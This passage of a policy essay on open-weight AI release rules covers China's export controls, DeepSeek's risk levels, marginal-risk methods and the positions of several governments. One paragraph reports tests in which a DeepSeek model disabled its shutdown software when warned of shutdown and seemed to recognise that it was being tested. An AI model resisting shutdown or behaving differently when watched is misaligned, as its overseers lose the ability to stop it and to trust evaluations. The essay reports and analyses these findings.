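The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the restricted models as trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security. This added condition would make the rule much narrower. The top-ten condition is vague because the draft names no ranking and a model could qualify on a single measure. A developer could avoid the size condition by building a model just under 2 trillion parameters.

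China's draft export controls treat a hosted service differently from a transfer of technology. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the controls on large models would not cover some digital services. Installing a covered model on overseas machines would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own infrastructure abroad could qualify for an automatic licence.

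China's commerce ministry says it wants to encourage open-source development, and open-source projects could get automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry is more worried about technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code on its own. Ding and Anderson describe a proposed ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. General models could then remain open to the world while the strongest cyber tools are kept in China.

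Developers must already register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries work on the final rules. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk. The controls don't cover technology that is already public, so sharing K3's published weights would remain legal. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

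## How developers and governments decide what to publish

A developer has the most control over a model's weights before it publishes them. It can delay the release, weaken the model, offer only hosted access, or drop the model. Because publication can't be undone, a developer has a reason to wait if it is unsure how dangerous a model is. But waiting delays the benefits, and it helps only if someone uses the time to learn about the risk or prepare for it.

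### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI spent those nine months studying possible misuse, and described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, and that of text from the version with 774 million weights at 6.72, so the last stage of the release seemed to add little. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse, and had built a detector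 that recognized about 95% of the full model's text.

In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full-size GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could therefore get a close imitation of the model during the last three months that OpenAI withheld it. The lack of misuse doesn't show that the staged release worked, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm.

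### DeepSeek's three levels

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its rules for releasing risky models. The rules cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gives a model a separate level in each area, so a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still reach the top level for hacking. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists the conditions for release.

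| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before release | Extra conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | No special approval | None |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict precautions and explicit approval | Tests without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
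| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis | A sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek must demonstrate and record internally |

A red line marks an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after the company's precautions. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek's own AI ethics committee gives the approval at L2. If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin at L3, it can delay releasing the weights, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities.

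DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that permission to offer a model on the website or to other companies' software doesn't extend to publishing the files. DeepSeek could therefore offer a model to customers indefinitely without releasing its weights.

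Before publishing weights, DeepSeek also has to test the model without the filters that protect its online service. This is sensible, but refusals trained into the weights would still work during such a test. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI removed these refusals before testing. If DeepSeek only switches off its filters, it will underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

The safety margin is harder to judge than the test. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment and on an international discussion that is still taking shape, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The company sets the red lines, measures how close its models come to them and keeps the records, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if it reduced the margin to release a popular model.

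Loss of control fits the three levels especially badly because a model's tendency to resist shutdown depends on the situation, whereas a company can rank models by how well they hack. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through DeepSeek's hosted service. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, and anyone who runs published weights writes those instructions. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* adds that the model often seemed to recognize that Fangcun was testing it, so it might behave differently in normal use. The same problem could undermine any margin that DeepSeek calculates from tests before release.

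Even so, these rules are a considerable change for DeepSeek. It apparently ran no safety tests before publishing the weights of V3.2 in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and the French developer Mistral. That month DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle and that the company would open even its strongest models. Аргументы и факты's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, which relays his remarks from Russian-language accounts, points out that this promise is no longer unconditional. DeepSeek still rejects the idea that openness is itself a risk, and it hasn't closed any model under the new rules.

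DeepSeek was not unusual in publishing so little about safety. According to the Actualno article, SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for 3.6% of them, or about 31.

### An invented model under these rules

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model called Heron and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area. DeepSeek hasn't published a scale like this, so all the numbers are made up.

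| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Best model of any kind | Heron | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 45 | 75 | 58 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 72 | 55 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 38 | L1 |

One L3 result is enough to hold back the weights. DeepSeek analyzes how close Heron comes to its red lines and approves a hosted service with filters against hacking requests. When it then considers publishing the weights, it tests Heron without those filters. Heron breaks into most of the practice networks, and DeepSeek's experts decide that it comes too close to the red lines.

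DeepSeek could wait, or it could train a second version with much less material about exploiting software. Suppose that version scores 60 on cyberattacks, which puts it at L2 for both cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. DeepSeek can then publish it if the red-line analysis and the tests without guardrails go well and the ethics committee agrees. If DeepSeek had instead trained Heron to refuse hacking requests, the score might also have fallen to 60, but someone with the weights could restore most of the lost 12 points by fine-tuning.

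Suppose DeepSeek waits, and six months later a rival publishes a model that scores 78 on cyberattacks and 60 on chemical and biological threats. Heron hasn't changed, but it is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model in every area. It drops to L1, and DeepSeek can publish the original weights without showing any margin.

### Marginal risk

The case for letting Heron out at that point rests on marginal risk, or how much harm the release would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to do six things:

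1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Phishing shows why existing defenses matter. A language model can write a convincing fake email from a bank, but so can a person, and an email service can block a malicious link in either case. Evidence that a model writes good phishing emails is therefore only part of what the method requires. Kapoor and co-authors found that most studies of misuse had skipped some of the steps. Based on the evidence available at the time, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automatically finding software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

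The method of estimating marginal risk has held up better than the judgment about software flaws, which predates models that can turn hundreds of browser crashes into working exploits. Each estimate needs a date, because the new model and everything it is compared with keep changing.

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, then decided to publish it largely on the basis of a comparison of this kind. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the comparison was "based on a moving target" and that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw it. Within weeks, they write, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

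### Whether relative thresholds drift upwards

The marginal risk of a release is the change it makes to the expected yearly harm from misuse, given the other models and tools available. Wallace and colleagues warned that small additions can accumulate. If 20 successive releases each raise expected harm by 5%, the total rises to 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times the original level.

DeepSeek's L1 rule can't start this process, because a model at L1 is weaker than the strongest open-weight model and publishing it doesn't raise the highest level of ability that people can download. That level rises only when DeepSeek releases a model at L2 or L3, or when a developer with looser rules releases a stronger one. The upper limit of L2 is the global frontier, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep raising with closed models. If DeepSeek's ethics committee approved every L2 model, open-weight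 models could keep getting stronger as the frontier rises, without DeepSeek ever having to show the safety margin required at L3.

The red-line analysis at L2 is supposed to prevent this, and it will if the red lines don't change. An outcome such as a novice making a dangerous virus doesn't become more acceptable because another company has published a stronger model. But experts' judgments can shift as they get used to more capable models, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to let that happen.

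The bigger gap is at L1. If a careless developer publishes a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek's levels allow the release of every weaker model, including one that also crosses the line. The marginal risk may still be small if attackers can already download the stronger model. But a model that scores slightly lower and runs on a laptop could reach far more people than one that needs eight expensive processors, and comparing only the models' abilities wouldn't account for this. Small testing errors could also let a model that is slightly stronger than competing models pass as L1.

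Other companies' rules include similar comparisons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay stricter than the rival, which slows the weakening of safeguards but doesn't stop it. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for developers, doesn't require companies to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is inferior to an available open-weight model. One company's release could therefore lead several others to loosen their security.

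It is too early to say whether DeepSeek's rules will have this effect, because they are only days old. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by months for years, but most developers had no published thresholds during that time. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) trace the problem to the lack of a common standard, because one company can release, with hardly any testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to open. They want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with more access as the evidence improves. Relative thresholds would be much safer if every developer also observed the same fixed upper limit.

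### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026 by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and the developer Z.AI, applies only to models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the frontier. It sets fixed limits for these models, called "red lines", and early warnings, called "yellow lines", that should lead a developer to tighten its precautions before reaching a red line. Both come from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI.

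Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that a developer should stop and investigate at a lower level of ability if it plans to publish the weights. A company with a hosted model can tolerate somewhat more ability because its filters and account checks absorb part of the risk. To set the margin for an open model, the developer considers four things:

- where people will run the model, which it can't control after release
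- who might misuse it
- what the model's abilities would let them do
- how well society could withstand the attempt

A model's skill at finding software flaws is less dangerous in a country whose hospitals install security updates within days than in one whose hospitals take a year. A developer that publishes its parameters worldwide has to plan for the slower hospitals.

The framework and DeepSeek's rules differ on loss of control. DeepSeek counts it among the four areas that can lead it to keep weights closed. Concordia AI and Z.AI adopt red lines for it too, but leave it out of the list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. Fangcun's shutdown tests don't settle whether it does, since customers of a hosted service can also give a model careless instructions. But publication makes a misbehaving model harder to stop,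 because a host can switch off only the copies it runs.

The framework is voluntary, and Z.AI has a stake in it because it publishes large models. Concordia AI and Z.AI acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. A developer that adopted the whole framework would still have to decide for itself how large a margin is enough.

### Choices by Alibaba, Tencent and Meta

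Companies had started to withhold models before DeepSeek wrote down its rules. In spring 2026 Alibaba kept its best model proprietary for the first time. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes this to company strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai went on publishing their best models and the Chinese government didn't stop them. Alibaba also withheld its latest flagship, this time after the government had proposed export controls. It still publishes smaller models. On December 4 TechNode reported the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which, judging by its name, has 35 billion weights.

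Withholding a flagship model can be good for both safety and business, so a company's motives are hard to judge. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that Chinese developers were trying various ways to make money from the popularity of open models, with uncertain long-term prospects. An obvious solution is to charge for the best model and give away the others. DeepSeek might benefit from doing this. Inc. Russia notes that if DeepSeek closes its strongest models, corporate customers may come to depend more on its cloud service, though they could also switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot.

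Tencent published its Hy4 model with reduced cyber abilities, a compromise that lets researchers and companies study and adapt the model's other abilities. The amount of protection depends on whether Tencent kept those cyber abilities out of the model or only suppressed them.

For years, Meta was the best-known American advocate of open weights. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta could afford to publish its models because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, and in August it published the weights of another, Muse Glimmer. Meta now publishes some models and keeps others closed, much as Alibaba does.

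Meta's earlier releases also show that having a safety policy isn't enough. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published Llama 4 without releasing an assessment of the model against the company's own safety framework. DeepSeek's promise to record its safety margin internally would allow the same omission.

### What governments have decided

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided to wait. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that there wasn't enough evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act on it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left the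 decision to publish with their developers.

In August 2026 the White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary AI testing. Testing before release would be most useful for these models, since the developer can't repair every copy afterwards.

Still, there are reasons for the exemption. Most of the leading open models come from China, so a voluntary American program might mainly slow American competitors. Government testers can also download a published model and examine it without anyone's permission, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's R1-0528. But by then everyone else can download it too, so the results can only warn people.

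China's government has had more direct influence over developers. Before drafting its export controls, the commerce ministry met with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, including open ones, according to a Reuters report that Transpacifica analyzes. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* infers from the government's earlier restraint that officials didn't see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Officials also had a reason to allow open releases, which have put Chinese technology into products all over the world.

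### The argument over limits

The July 2026 industry letter in defense of open weights and Dario Amodei's reply disagree about whether publication helps or hinders work on safeguards. The answer depends partly on the safeguard. Research on tamper resistance needs models that outsiders can change, and the TamperBench team could compare 21 models only because their weights were public. Monitoring and account bans, the safeguards Anthropic relies on most, gain nothing from publication. The letter's other argument is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. This argument is stronger for a software company, which can run an open model over its own code and fix what it finds before the next release, than for a small clinic with old equipment, which faces the same attackers but has nobody to run the model.

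Google and Microsoft, which signed the letter, rent out machines that run open models, so they have money at stake, as Nvidia and Anthropic do. These financial interests are a reason to give more weight to evidence from people with less to gain, but they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, has proposed scheduled releases as a compromise between open and closed release. Defenders would have time to repair software with the strongest models before everyone gets the weights, and researchers would know when to expect them. If open models match closed ones after four to seven months, a developer that waits a year will usually publish something people can already get elsewhere, while one that waits two months gives defenders very little time.

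Time also helps more against some dangers than others. Companies can patch a browser in weeks, but nobody can guarantee that people will be protected against a new virus by a fixed date. A schedule would work better if a developer could postpone a release that fails its tests. It would then somewhat resemble DeepSeek's rules, with a default release date added.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to limits on open models. A strong argument for its position is that limits restrict people who obey the law, while a determined attacker can use an older copy, a stolen account or a model from another country. Limits can also protect large companies from cheaper competitors, and they let officials decide which research tools the public may have. Supporters of limits usually reply that even an imperfect limit delays attackers, and that most criminals are less determined than an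 intelligence service.

Foreign alternatives may be the hardest part of the objection for American policymakers to answer. Transpacifica writes that Chinese companies now supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. If the United States restricted its own developers, most of that supply would continue, and what people could download would depend mainly on the Chinese government and companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI.
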